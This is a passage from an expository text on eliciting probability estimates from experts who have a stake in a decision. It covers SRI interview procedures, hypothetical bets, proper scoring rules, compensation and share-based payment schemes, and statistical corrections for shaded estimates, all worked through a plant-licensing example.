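Once the regulator has chosen its experts, an analyst interviews each of them to get the probabilities. Decision analysts at Stanford Research Institute developed a procedure for this in the 1970s, mainly from their work with consulting clients. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes the procedure. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) is a guide for interviewers with five stages: motivating the expert, structuring the question, conditioning her judgment, encoding it as probabilities, and verifying the result.

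A typical interview lasts 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of all interviews, the work before the first probability takes longer than encoding the probabilities, especially when the expert is deeply involved in the project. Suppose the regulator asks such an expert, the sponsor's engineer, for the probability of a leak and the cost of cleaning one up. A low figure for either helps the sponsor.

### Asking about interests first

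In the motivating stage, the analyst explains the task and then asks what the expert stands to gain or lose. Staël von Holstein and Matheson want the analyst and the expert to discuss openly any payoffs attached to the answer and any ways that others might misuse it. The analyst could ask the engineer what happens to her job if the regulator refuses the license, who at her firm will see her figures, and whether she has already given an estimate in public. Her answers help the analyst see which direction of error to watch for and choose which kinds of question to use later.

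The analyst also tries to remove some reasons for shading. If an expert fears being held to her number, the analyst points out that a probability distribution, which spreads probability over the possible values, doesn't commit her to anything. If she is partly responsible for the outcome, the analyst steers the conversation to causes outside her control, such as a faulty batch of seals from a supplier. She can then admit that the plant might leak without implying that it would be her fault.

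Renooij also advises telling experts that there are no right or wrong answers, because experts who expect someone to check their numbers are less willing to cooperate. This could backfire with the sponsor's engineer, who may be more willing to state 0.08 if she thinks nobody can call it wrong. It would be safer to tell her that the analyst will record her reasons and that other specialists will read them.

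### Defining the quantity

In the structuring stage, the analyst defines exactly what the expert will estimate. A definition passes Staël von Holstein and Matheson's clairvoyant test if someone who knew the future could give the value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask about the kind of wheat, the date and the exchange.

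"The cost of a leak" fails too. It could mean the sponsor's repair bill or what everyone spends in total. An engineer who wants a low figure can truthfully give the repair bill and let the regulator take it for the total. To prevent this, the analyst might define the cost as what the sponsor, its insurers and public bodies together spend on containment, cleanup and compensation within ten years of a leak of more than 1,000 liters, in today's dollars.

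Experts also make assumptions without stating them. According to Staël von Holstein and Matheson, people often leave out strikes, price controls or wars because they don't feel responsible for considering them. The engineer may assume her firm will carry out every inspection on schedule. The firm controls the inspections, so the analyst should ask for the probability of a leak with yearly inspections and then with inspections every three years. If the two answers differ a lot, the regulator can make yearly inspections a condition of the license.

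### Breaking the event into parts

The analyst can also ask about the steps that lead to an event instead of the event. Suppose a leak happens only if a seal cracks, the inspectors miss the crack, and the containment fails. The engineer's credences for these steps are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.5, where each of the last two assumes the earlier steps have happened. Their product is 0.14.

This does not stop her from shading. If she lowers each of the three figures by about a sixth, none of them looks strange, but the product falls to 0.08. The method helps when records or other people can supply some of the parts:

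| Parts the records settle | Cracks | Missed | Containment fails | Leak | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.080 | License |
| Missed cracks | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.097 | License |
| Missed cracks and containment | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.116 | Refuse |

No record can settle how often an unbuilt plant will leak, but inspection reports from other plants can show how often inspectors miss cracks.

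Whoever chooses how to break down the question can also influence the answer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that the way an analyst prunes a fault tree (a diagram of the ways something can fail) changes the probabilities people give to the remaining branches. Staël von Holstein and Matheson want the expert to help choose the breakdown, which is sensible because she knows the plant. But an expert with a stake in the decision might leave out a branch, so someone without that stake should check the breakdown.

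There is a little evidence that estimating the parts of a quantity separately improves accuracy. In a 1976 article that Howard and Matheson reprint, E. C. Capen describes asking 33 people, most of them technically trained, for a range that had a 90% chance of containing the number of beans in a jar. The jar held 951 beans, and only 12 of the ranges included that number. Three other people each estimated the jar's length, width, height and packing density, and a computer combined each person's answers into a range. All three ranges included 951. But three people is a very small sample, and none of them had a reason to want more beans or fewer.

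### Evidence before numbers

In the conditioning stage, the analyst asks what the expert knows before asking for any figure. Staël von Holstein and Matheson want the expert to decide early what information is relevant, since information that comes up late in the session can invalidate all the earlier answers. Asking for the evidence first also helps when the expert has a stake in the decision, because once the engineer has stated a low cost, she may choose her evidence to defend it.

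The analyst separates what is particular to this plant from what is known about plants like it. Suppose the engineer points to the new seals and estimates that a cleanup would cost about $30 million, while past cleanups at similar plants cost $70 million on average. The analyst asks how well details such as the type of seal have predicted the differences in cost between those plants. If they have predicted the differences perfectly, the engineer can keep her estimate of $30 million. If they have predicted nothing, she should say $70 million. Usually the right figure is somewhere between, which Staël von Holstein and Matheson explain to experts by saying that "things are rarely as good as one hopes nor as bad as one fears."

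This step was designed to correct a cognitive bias, the habit of giving too little weight to general experience. It should also limit shading, because the engineer did not choose the average cost of past cleanups. She could still influence that average by deciding which plants count as similar, so the analyst should settle the list of plants before anyone looks up the costs.

### Reasons the favored answer could be wrong

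The analyst then asks the engineer to imagine that a bad outcome has already happened. "It is ten years from now, and the cleanup has cost $150 million. What happened?" Staël von Holstein and Matheson find that people can explain an outcome fairly easily once someone tells them it has occurred, even hypothetically. The engineer might remember that contaminated water could reach the river, a possibility she had not counted.

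They also suggest asking people who are defending a plan to list the outside factors that could upset it. Each may seem too unlikely to matter, but if ten independent things each have a 5% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one will is about 40%.

The analyst should ask for explanations of good outcomes as well. People judge an event more likely when they can tell a coherent story about it, so an analyst who asked only about disasters could push the engineer's estimates of their probability too high.

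Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite an experiment by Chapman and Johnson in which thinking of reasons against a starting value reduced anchoring on it. People anchor even when they have no stake in the outcome, so the mock lawsuits are better evidence about interested experts. In their 1997 experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff waited until the litigants had read the case file, then explained the bias to some of them, said it might come from not thinking about the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses.

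| | No help | Explanation and list of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of litigants | 26 | 23 |
| Plaintiffs' average prediction minus defendants' | $21,783 | $4,674 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 (35%) | 1 (4%) |

The gap between the two sides' predictions shrank by almost four fifths. The difference in settlements would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The list probably caused most of the effect, because a warning about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier experiment. This fits the explanation that people persuade themselves by preparing only one side.

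The result may not carry over fully to the sponsor's engineer. The litigants were students who had held their side for less than an hour, were rewarded for accurate predictions, and had no reason to hide a weakness from the researchers. The engineer could list three trivial weaknesses and leave out the one that matters. The benefit of the list might also shrink if the experiment were repeated, as the effect of knowing one's role did. And two predictions can move closer together without moving closer to the judge's award.

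Still, asking for a list takes only a few minutes. The analyst can also compare the engineer's list with one from the rival firm's engineer and ask her about anything that appears only on the rival's list.

### Probabilities and hypothetical bets

In the encoding stage, Staël von Holstein and Matheson don't ask directly for numbers at first. They use a probability wheel, a disk with an orange sector and a blue sector that the analyst can resize. The analyst asks the engineer whether she would rather have a bet that pays if the cleanup costs less than $80 million or one that pays if the wheel stops with the pointer on orange. The analyst resizes the orange sector until she can't choose. If orange then covers 70% of the wheel, her probability that the cleanup will cost less than $80 million is 0.7.

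The analyst repeats this for five to ten values, in no particular order, and plots the answers where the interviewee can't see them, so that the interviewee doesn't adjust later answers to fit a smooth curve. These rules also make it somewhat harder for the interviewee to steer the result, because she has to work out what each answer implies as she gives it. The wheel works badly for probabilities below about 0.1, since people can't easily tell small sectors apart. This is a drawback in the licensing case, where the threshold is 0.10. For the probability of a leak, the analyst could use an imaginary urn of 1,000 balls instead.

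Hypothetical bets can also check a figure the expert has already given. Suppose the engineer gives $40 million as her median, meaning she thinks the cleanup is equally likely to cost more or less than that. The analyst offers her a choice between two bets, one that pays $1,000 if the cost is above $40 million and one that pays $1,000 if it is below. If $40 million is really her median, she shouldn't care which bet she gets. She chooses "above", so she must think the cost is more likely than not to exceed $40 million. The analyst points this out and moves the dividing line. She still prefers "above" at $50 million, prefers "below" at $60 million, and can't choose at $55 million, so her median is $55 million.

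The test can work because the imaginary prize does not depend on the license. Her best chance of winning it is to pick the likelier side, which directs her attention to the cost rather than to what the regulator will do with her answer. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt write that most experts strongly prefer one of the two bets and that it is then easy to convince them to move the median. They don't give figures for how far the medians move.

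A preference for "above" does not prove that her stake lowered the first answer. Cleanup costs often have a long upper tail, with a small chance of a very expensive leak, which puts the most likely cost below the median. An engineer who misunderstood the question and gave the most likely cost instead of the median could also say 40 and then choose "above". The analyst would correct the answer the same way in either case.

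The analyst can check the range with a further pair of bets. Suppose the engineer gives a 50% probability that the cost will fall between $42 million and $75 million. She should then be indifferent between a bet on that range and a bet on everything outside it. If she prefers to bet on the outside, her range is too narrow, perhaps because she thinks an expert should sound certain.

The test works only if the bets bring out a belief that differs from the stated figure:

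| Engineer | Her real median | Stated median | Choice between bets at 40 | Median after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered hastily, leaning toward the figure she hoped for | 55 | 40 | "Above" | 55 |
| Misreports deliberately | 55 | 40 | "No preference" | 40 |
| Has persuaded herself | 40 | 40 | "No preference" | 40 |

Someone who misreports on purpose can see what the bets are for. She loses nothing by claiming to have no preference, because the prizes are imaginary, though a real payment could change that. Her answers to the wheel questions also have to be consistent, but she can manage this by answering all of them as if the plant were slightly safer than she believes.

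The self-persuaded engineer sincerely believes her figure, so only the earlier questions about evidence and about what could go wrong might change her answer.

### Checking the finished curve

In the verifying stage, the analyst draws a curve through the expert's answers, shows it to her and explains what it implies. In one example from Staël von Holstein and Matheson, an expert's answers about a new component gave a 17% probability that the average time between failures would be 105 to 110 hours, and zero probability that it would be longer. They suggest this may be because the specification called for 110 hours and the developers had no incentive to do better. Even so, they think an expert would usually want to leave some probability above 110.

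A curve that stops abruptly at a promised figure may reflect the promise more than the evidence. If the engineer's curve for the cleanup cost ended exactly at the limit of her firm's insurance, the analyst should ask why a leak could not cost more. The analyst can't tell from the shape alone whether the engineer is misreporting or has mistaken the limit for a forecast.

The analyst then picks a few points on the curve and offers bets on them. If the curve gives a 65% probability to a cost below $65 million, the engineer should be indifferent between betting on that and betting on orange on a wheel that is 65% orange. Renooij adds a check on whether experts' answers match their earlier ones. A careless expert may fail it, but an engineer who has come to believe her own biased estimate should pass, and so should one who deliberately misreports and remembers what she said.

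### Tests of the techniques

Staël von Holstein and Matheson claim that by the time the analyst asks for probabilities, the first three stages have "eliminated or greatly reduced" the effects of motivational biases. They do not measure the reduction, and they acknowledge that laboratory research had not addressed the main problems of interviewing experts for real decisions. Researchers have tested some of the techniques, but mostly on errors that people make even with no stake in the decision.

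Capen's work with petroleum engineers, for example, dealt with ranges that were too narrow. He asked audiences for ranges around the answers to ten factual questions, such as the length of the Amazon. About 68% of the answers fell outside the ranges, whatever probability he asked the ranges to have. One audience of 143 people heard about this result before they started, and their ranges still missed 55% of the answers when they should have missed 10%. The warning therefore helped a little against overconfidence.

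| Technique | Who took part in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listing weaknesses in one's own case | Students with an assigned side | Gap between the sides 79% smaller |
| Thinking of reasons against a starting value | People without a stake | Less anchoring |
| Estimating the parts separately | People without a stake | 3 of 3 ranges correct, against 12 of 33 |
| Asking for the probability of a given value, not the value at a given probability | People without a stake | Less overconfidence |
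| Warning people about a bias | Students with an assigned side | No effect |
| Warning people about a bias | Engineers without a stake | Misses fell from about 68% to 55% |
| Asking about interests, defining the quantity tightly, hypothetical bets | – | Recommended from experience |

Analysts can't cite a measured reduction in bias for any technique in the last row, but they have other good reasons to use these techniques. A precise definition, for instance, makes a number usable whether or not the expert has a stake.

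Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend different techniques for different motivational biases. They suggest hypothetical bets and breaking an event into parts for both wishful thinking and excessive caution. They list neither technique for someone who favors a particular option, as the sponsor's engineer does. For that bias they recommend incentives, adequate accountability, and consulting people with other views.

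## Paying for accuracy when the expert also gains from the decision

A deliberate misreporter loses no money on a hypothetical bet, so the regulator could instead pay the engineer real money according to how close her estimate comes to what happens. Her firm will also reward her if the regulator grants the license, so the same answer would then affect her income in two ways.

### The quadratic scoring rule

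A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a reporter with no other stake expects most by stating her true credence. The best known is the quadratic rule, which set the tournament debaters' chances of a prize. Paid in money, it gives the engineer

*M*(1 − (*o* − *r*)²),

where *r* is the probability she states, *o* is 1 if the plant leaks and 0 if it doesn't, and *M* is the most she can earn.

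To see why honesty pays, let *p* be her credence. She expects a squared error of

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

She can't change *p*(1 − *p*) by stating a different figure. Her expected payment is therefore *M*(1 − *p*(1 − *p*)) if she is honest, and any other report *r* reduces it by *M*(*r* − *p*)².

That cost is small for small lies. If *M* is $1,000 and her credence is 0.14, she expects $879.60 for stating 0.14 and $876.00 for stating 0.08, which is only $3.60 less.

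### Adding a license worth *G*

Now suppose the engineer gains *G* if the regulator grants the license, which it does whenever *r* is below 0.10. If her credence is 0.14, she can get the license by stating a figure just under 0.10. This costs her *M* × 0.04², or 0.0016*M*, so she will be honest only if *M* is at least 625*G*. If her credence is 0.30, stating the same figure costs her 0.04*M*, so an *M* of 25*G* is enough.

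| Her credence | Shading needed (points) | Expected cost to her | *M* needed for honesty | Public's loss if she shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.0001*M* | 10,000*G* | 1 |
| 0.14 | 4 | 0.0016*M* | 625*G* | 4 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 0.01*M* | 100*G* | 10 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 0.04*M* | 25*G* | 20 |

Payment deters shading least when the expert's true probability is just above the threshold. The cost of shading grows with the square of the distance to the threshold, while the license is worth the full *G* at any distance. Shading is also most likely to succeed in this range, since a shift of a point or two is too small for anyone to notice but still changes the decision.

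The last column is somewhat reassuring, because the public loses least on the plants where shading is hardest to prevent. For any *M*, the engineer will shade only if her credence is within √(*G*/*M*) of the threshold, so the public loses at most 100√(*G*/*M*) units from a wrongly granted license. Paying 625*G* limits this loss to 4 units, and paying 10,000*G* limits it to 1 unit.

If her bonus is $10,000, then 625*G* is $6.25 million, and an honest engineer with a credence of 0.14 expects to collect about $5.5 million of it. The regulator could offset this by charging her a fixed fee of $5.5 million for taking part, which would not affect her choice of report. But she would then gain about $0.6 million if the plant never leaked and owe about $3.9 million if it did. Few engineers could pay that, and some of those who could would still refuse to sign.

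Some stakes have no threshold. Suppose the sponsor must post a larger deposit the higher the stated probability, and cuts the engineer's bonus to match, so that her gain falls by *g* for each unit of stated probability. She then chooses *r* to make −*M*(*r* − *p*)² − *gr* as large as possible, and the best choice is

*r* = *p* − *g*/(2*M*).

With *M* at $1,000, a bonus that falls by $1.20 per percentage point (*g* = $120) lowers her report from 0.14 to 0.08. Doubling *M* halves the shift. This kind of stake is easier to correct for than a threshold, because it shifts the report by the same amount whatever the expert's credence (unless the report reaches zero). A regulator that knew *g* could add the six points back.

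### Canceling the interest

Outbidding the bonus is expensive because the regulator leaves it in place. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) proposes canceling the bonus instead. In the paper's running example, a company's strategy chief asks a division head how likely a new product is to sell well. The division head would gain influence if the company developed the product, so she has a reason to say that success is likely.

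Boutilier's compensation rule pays the expert a proper score and deducts whatever she gains from the decision. In the licensing case, the regulator would pay *M*(1 − (*o* − *r*)²) if it refuses the license, and the same amount minus *G* if it grants it. The engineer's payment and bonus together then equal the score, whatever the regulator decides, so she does best by being honest at any positive *M*. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal has this form, though the proper score need not be quadratic. If the regulator knows the bonus is $10,000, it can set *M* at $1,000 instead of $6.25 million.

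With *M* this small, though, the engineer would owe the regulator about $9,000 every time it granted a license, so she would decline to take part. The regulator can fix this by adding $10,000 to every payment. She then gets the score alone if it grants the license and the score plus $10,000 if it refuses, so her total, counting her gain from the license, is the same either way. She also never does worse than she would by staying silent and hoping for the license, a condition Boutilier calls strong participation.

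One advantage of this rule is that the regulator doesn't have to reveal its threshold. It only has to promise to deduct from her payment whatever its decision is worth to her, and she can check the deduction afterwards. Keeping the threshold secret without the deduction would reduce her reason to shade her probability but not remove it, because she could still guess roughly where the threshold was.

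However, the regulator has to know what the expert gains from each decision, and under each outcome if her gain depends on whether the plant leaks. A contract states the size of her bonus, but not how much she values a promotion, her colleagues' jobs, or not contradicting what she told journalists last year. The regulator can't rely on her to report these values, because the larger the stake she declares, the more it pays her after a refusal. The sponsor could also promise her a second bonus after the regulator has fixed its deduction. Finally, a public body would have to explain why it pays a witness $10,000 more when it refuses a license.

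Boutilier concedes that the decision maker will rarely know the expert's interest exactly, but argues that it will usually know something about it. A strategy chief, for example, has at least a rough idea of what a project is worth to a division head. Boutilier assumes that the decision maker can place each of the expert's gains within a range of width δ. Using any estimates from within those ranges, it can ensure that she gains at most 2δ by misreporting. If it uses the same point in every range, such as the midpoint, she gains at most δ.

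Under the quadratic rule, a limit of δ on her gain means that she will shade by at most √(δ/*M*). If the regulator's ranges are $4,000 wide and *M* is $1 million, she might shade by up to 6 points. Without any compensation, the $10,000 bonus could have led her to shade by up to 10 points, so knowing her interest to within $4,000 removes less than half of the possible shading. Because the limit on shading falls only with the square root of δ, the regulator would have to know her interest to within $100 to reduce it to one point.

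Boutilier points out that misreporting hurts the decision maker only when it changes the decision. Penalties therefore need to be steep only near the thresholds, and steepest where the wrong choice does the most harm, so the decision maker can spend less. The quadratic rule penalizes an engineer who states 0.60 instead of 0.64 as heavily as one who states 0.10 instead of 0.14, although the regulator would refuse the license at either 0.60 or 0.64.

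He also recommends choosing experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's. Many employees and outside consultants fit this description. The sponsor's engineer is the opposite case, although a $10,000 payment is small compared with the harm a bad license could do.

### Plants that nobody builds

All of these payments depend on learning whether the plant leaks. In Boutilier's model, the outcome can be observed whatever the decision maker does, as with demand for a product or tomorrow's rain. But if the regulator refuses the license, nobody builds the plant, so nobody finds out whether it would have leaked.

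Suppose the regulator pays for accuracy only at plants it licenses. An engineer who honestly states 0.14 gets nothing, because her plant is not licensed. If she states 0.09, the plant is licensed, and she gets her bonus plus an expected 0.877*M* for accuracy. The accuracy payment now acts as a second bonus for the license, so raising *M* increases her incentive to understate the probability.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) showed that even an expert who doesn't care about the decision can gain by misreporting. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats their example, in which a decision maker chooses between an action with a 50% chance of success and one with a 25% chance. The decision maker pays the expert the logarithm of the probability she gave to the result that occurs. If the expert is honest, the decision maker chooses the better action and the expert expects a score of −0.69. If she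 claims that the better action has only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses the worse one, which is easier to predict, and she expects −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best.

One way to encourage honesty is to leave the choice of action partly to chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that experts in a market on the consequences of several actions have a strict incentive to be honest only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The same is almost always true of a single expert. The decision maker must also divide each payment by the probability with which it chose the action taken. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question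 per exam. If any question might be graded, and those less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

A regulator could apply this by licensing, at random, one in twenty of the plants it would otherwise refuse, and paying the engineer twenty times the usual score for those plants. For a plant with a leak probability of 0.14, the public would lose 4 units one time in twenty, or 0.2 on average. Although that average loss is small, no regulator could tell the neighbors that it had licensed an unsafe plant to test an engineer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a commitment may not be credible. They also assume that experts have no preference among the actions, so the regulator would still have to cancel the bonus.

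The regulator's response to a forecast can also change the probability of the event. Suppose the regulator orders extra inspections whenever an engineer states 0.10 or more, and the inspections lower the probability of a leak from 0.14 to 0.05. No single figure she states can then be correct, because stating 0.14 lowers the probability to 0.05 and stating 0.05 leaves it at 0.14. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct forecast does exist if the forecaster gives a separate probability for each response, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. An analyst already elicits this kind of forecast by asking for the probability of a leak with yearly inspections and with inspections every three years. Boeken and colleagues also prove that ordinary scoring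 rules can still reward wrong answers, because the forecaster can influence which answer gets tested.

### Paying in shares

The regulator could give the engineer a share of the result instead of rewarding accuracy. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a decision maker who follows an expert's recommendation and then pays according to the outcome. They show that the only payment rules that never reward bad recommendations give or sell the expert shares in the project, which pay in proportion to the decision maker's gain. Under a rule that rewards accurate predictions of the outcome, the expert would recommend a project certain to fail over one with good but uncertain prospects, because the failure is easier to predict.

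In the licensing case, say that each unit of public value is worth $1 million, so that a plant is worth $10 million if it never leaks and −$90 million if it does. A 0.25% share gives the engineer $25,000 for a plant that doesn't leak and costs her $225,000 for one that does. With a credence of 0.14, she expects the share to lose

0.14 × $225,000 − 0.86 × $25,000 = $10,000,

which exactly offsets her bonus. If the regulator refuses the license, the share is worth nothing, so nobody needs to know whether the unbuilt plant would have leaked.

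The share is also far smaller than the quadratic payment. Let *K* be the difference between what the share pays without a leak and with one, here $250,000. If her credence is above the threshold, getting the license costs her *K*(*p* − 0.10), which grows in proportion to the distance and not to its square:

| Her credence | Quadratic rule: *M* needed | Share: *K* needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10,000*G* | 100*G* |
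| 0.14 | 625*G* | 25*G* |
| 0.30 | 25*G* | 5*G* |

The share does better because it puts the whole penalty at the threshold, as Boutilier's argument suggests it should. A smaller weakness remains just above the threshold, which the regulator can remove by also deducting the bonus, if it knows how large the bonus is.

A fixed share reveals only whether the engineer thinks the plant is worth licensing. To learn how good she thinks it is, the regulator can offer more shares at rising prices and watch where she stops buying. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, give a formula that works this way. If the expert reports that the chosen action has an expected value of *U*, and the result turns out to be worth *u*, she gets 2*Uu* − *U*². In effect, she buys 2*U* shares for a total price of *U*². An engineer whose credence is 0.07 thinks the plant is worth 3 units,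 and she expects 9 from an honest report. If she exaggerates and reports 5, she expects 2 × 5 × 3 − 25, which is only 5. (The regulator can scale the unit down to a few dollars.)

This formula alone fails when a bonus is at stake. The engineer could report an expected value just above zero, buy almost no shares and get the license nearly free, so the regulator would also have to make her hold the fixed share.

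Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the decision maker cannot strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the expected value. If the plant either leaks or doesn't, the expected value is enough, because an expected value of 3 corresponds to only one probability, 0.07. If leaks can be small or large, many combinations of probabilities would give the same expected value, and the engineer would have no financial reason to report the right one.

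Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when several experts take part, none of them should be able to profit from the project going badly. This would rule out letting the rival firm's engineer bet on a leak, even as a way to back her opinion, because the bet would give her a reason to recommend a bad plant.

Hudson rewards each of two or more predictors for being more accurate than the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the decision maker toward an easily predicted action, because that raises everyone's score equally. This works even when the decision maker always takes the action that looks best. Hudson designed the method for AI systems that make predictions and tested it by training models in a toy environment, where it improved both their accuracy and the decision maker's results. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and care only about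 their scores. A contract that depends on the license would break the second assumption, because comparing scores with a rival does not offset the gain from the contract.

### Hedging against a leak

If the engineer owns a house downstream, paying her for accuracy can make her overstate the risk.

Under the quadratic rule, an engineer who states a higher probability gets more money if the plant leaks and less if it doesn't, so a high report insures her just as a bet on a leak would. If she is risk-averse, let *k* be how many times as much an extra dollar is worth to her after a leak as without one. Her expected satisfaction is greatest when

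*r*/(1 − *r*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*),

so she multiplies the odds of a leak by *k*. With *k* at 2, a credence of 0.14 becomes a report of about 0.25, the same figure that an analyst would have inferred from her bets.

At 0.25 the regulator still refuses the license, so the hedge does no harm, but it can with a better plant. If the engineer's credence is 0.07, she reports 0.13, and the regulator turns down a plant worth +3 to the public. Any credence between about 0.053 and 0.10 would have the same result. If she also has a bonus riding on the license, the bonus gives her a reason to report a lower probability and the house a reason to report a higher one, and the two would balance only by luck.

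Kadane and Winkler worked out when a stake distorts the reported probability in a 1988 article, *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999). If a dollar is always worth the same to the expert, she reports her credence under all three of the methods they studied, even if she owns a house downstream. A leak would lower her wealth, but it wouldn't make extra money worth more to her. Risk aversion combined with a stake in the outcome can distort her answer under all three methods.

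Small payments alone do not solve this problem, as Kadane and Winkler (1987) show in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*. People are not risk-averse about a dollar, and the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti relied on an assumption of this kind, which he called the hypothesis of rigidity. But *k* in the formula above depends on the loss of the house, so it stays at about 2 however small the payment is. Kadane and Winkler add the condition that the expert's fortune, apart from the payments, must not depend on the event. A regulator could meet this condition by insuring the engineer's house or by asking someone who lives elsewhere.

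Small payments help when the expert has no stake in the outcome, because the payment is then the only source of risk. Large payments distort even her report. Suppose a regulator offers the quadratic rule to an engineer with $500,000 in savings and no house downstream, whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her wealth. To keep her from understating the risk, the regulator sets *M* at $6.25 million, the sum needed to outweigh a $10,000 bonus at a credence of 0.14. A leak would now cost her millions in lost payment, so she hedges by reporting about 0.245, which overstates the risk by about ten percentage points.

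Paying in chances of winning a single prize prevents risk aversion from distorting reports. The debaters' accuracy changed only their probability of winning a fixed sum, so each would end up either with the prize or without it. But if the engineer has a house downstream, she will want the prize more after a leak, so she will shift her report to raise her chance of winning it in that case, just as she would if she were paid in money.

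### An engineer who believes her own figure

None of these payments would correct an engineer who has persuaded herself that the probability is 0.08. She expects to earn the most under the quadratic rule by reporting 0.08, whatever the value of *M*, and canceling her bonus would not change her answer. If the evidence supports 0.14, her mistake costs her 0.0036*M* on average, but she doesn't know she is making it.

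She would even welcome the 0.25% share, because at a credence of 0.08 she expects to earn $5,000 from it. An engineer who privately believed 0.14 would expect to lose $10,000. Her willingness to hold the share is decent evidence that she believes her stated figure, so it might well persuade the regulator to trust a figure that is six points too low.

Money could still improve the engineer's belief if it made her look harder at the evidence before settling on one. Boutilier lists this as a purpose of scoring rules, along with encouraging honesty. The evidence on people who argue for a side isn't encouraging. Making the prize ten times larger did not detectably narrow the debaters' gap on facts, though they had no chance to look anything up. A prize would probably do more good if the regulator offered it before the engineer started on her firm's safety case, when she might still read the maintenance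 records without looking for reasons to license the plant.

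## Detecting a shaded probability and correcting it

After the interviews, the regulator has two estimates of the probability of a leak, 0.08 from the sponsor's engineer and 0.20 from the rival firm's engineer. The analyst can't tell from these numbers alone how much either engineer's stake affected the answer, but can look for signs of shading by comparing the estimates with other answers and with what happened in earlier cases.

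### Comparing the parties' answers

If both engineers have seen the same evidence and would otherwise agree, the 12 points between them are the total amount of shading, but the gap doesn't show who shaded their estimate. They might both believe 0.14, or the sponsor's engineer might honestly believe 0.08. They might also honestly disagree, in which case some or all of the gap might not be shading.

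One pair of answers is weak evidence. The tournament debaters' answers had a standard deviation of about 29 points, so it would take roughly 130 people on each side for a gap of 7 points to reach twice its standard error. A regulator with only two engineers has to ask each of them more questions. Some should be questions where a high answer helps the sponsor, such as the probability that inspectors will notice a cracked seal. An engineer who tends to give low numbers will then help the sponsor on some questions and hurt it on others. An engineer whose answers favor the sponsor on every question is either shading or has a good opinion of the plant, and the analyst can ask for the reasons behind that opinion.

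The analyst can also check whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up to more than one. Suppose engineers from three firms competing for one contract each give the probability that their own firm will win, and the figures are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. These add up to 1.35, but only one firm can win, so together they are at least 0.35 too high. The analyst can find this out before the contract is awarded. With only two outcomes, the check gives the same result as comparing the two parties' probabilities for one outcome. The sponsor's engineer gives 0.92 for no leak and the rival gives 0.20 for a leak. The sum exceeds one by 0.12, which is also the difference between their probabilities of a leak, 0.08 and 0.20.

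When three rival firms estimate their own chances of winning and the estimates add up to 1.35, their stakes may not explain the whole excess, because focusing on one contestant may be enough to make its win seem likelier. The analyst could ask three engineers without a stake to estimate one firm's chance each. If their answers add up to 1.15, the stakes probably explain only about 0.20 of the 0.35 excess. Dividing each firm's estimate by 1.35 would make the total 1, but it would also cut an honest 0.40 to 0.30.

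A single engineer can contradict herself too. A probability of 0.08 over a plant's 40-year life is about 1 in 480 per year. If she ordered spare seals assuming 1 in 265 per year, that implies 0.14 over the same 40 years. She had no reason to understate the second figure, because a low one would have left her firm short of seals.

### Questions with and without the stake

The analyst can test this more systematically by asking the engineer about plants in which her firm has no interest, and asking an outside engineer about the same plants:

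| Average stated probability of a leak | Unrelated plants | Plants her firm wants licensed |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's engineer | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Outside engineer | 0.12 | 0.15 |

Her probability of a leak is one point lower than the outsider's for plants where she has no stake and seven points lower where she has one, so the gap is six points wider when she has a stake. But she also knows her own firm's plants better than he does, and they may be safer. Only a record of which plants leaked can distinguish bias from better knowledge.

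### A correction from past reports

Seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, provide such a record. Suppose a consultant has reported on many plants that have since run for their full lives. Her stated probabilities averaged 0.06, and 10% of the plants leaked. Analysts usually measure the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

ln(0.10/0.90) − ln(0.06/0.94) = −2.20 + 2.75 = 0.55.

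She now states a probability of 0.08 for a new plant, which is −2.44 in log-odds. Adding the correction of 0.55 gives −1.89, or a probability of about 0.13. (This is equivalent to multiplying the odds by 1.74.) The regulator would grant the license at 0.08 but should refuse it at 0.13, because licensing then has an expected value of −3.

Adding the four-point difference directly would give a similar answer here, 0.12. But for a very safe plant, it would raise 0.001 to an absurd 0.041, while the log-odds correction raises it to 0.0017.

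The correction needs a lot of data. With 50 past plants, the consultant's figures predict three leaks and the record shows five. A perfectly honest consultant would see five or more about 18% of the time. The next table gives 95% intervals for the corrected figure if 10% of the plants leaked:

| Past plants | Leaks | Corrected figure for a stated 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.06 to 0.28 |
| 250 | 25 | 0.09 to 0.19 |
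| 500 | 50 | 0.10 to 0.17 |

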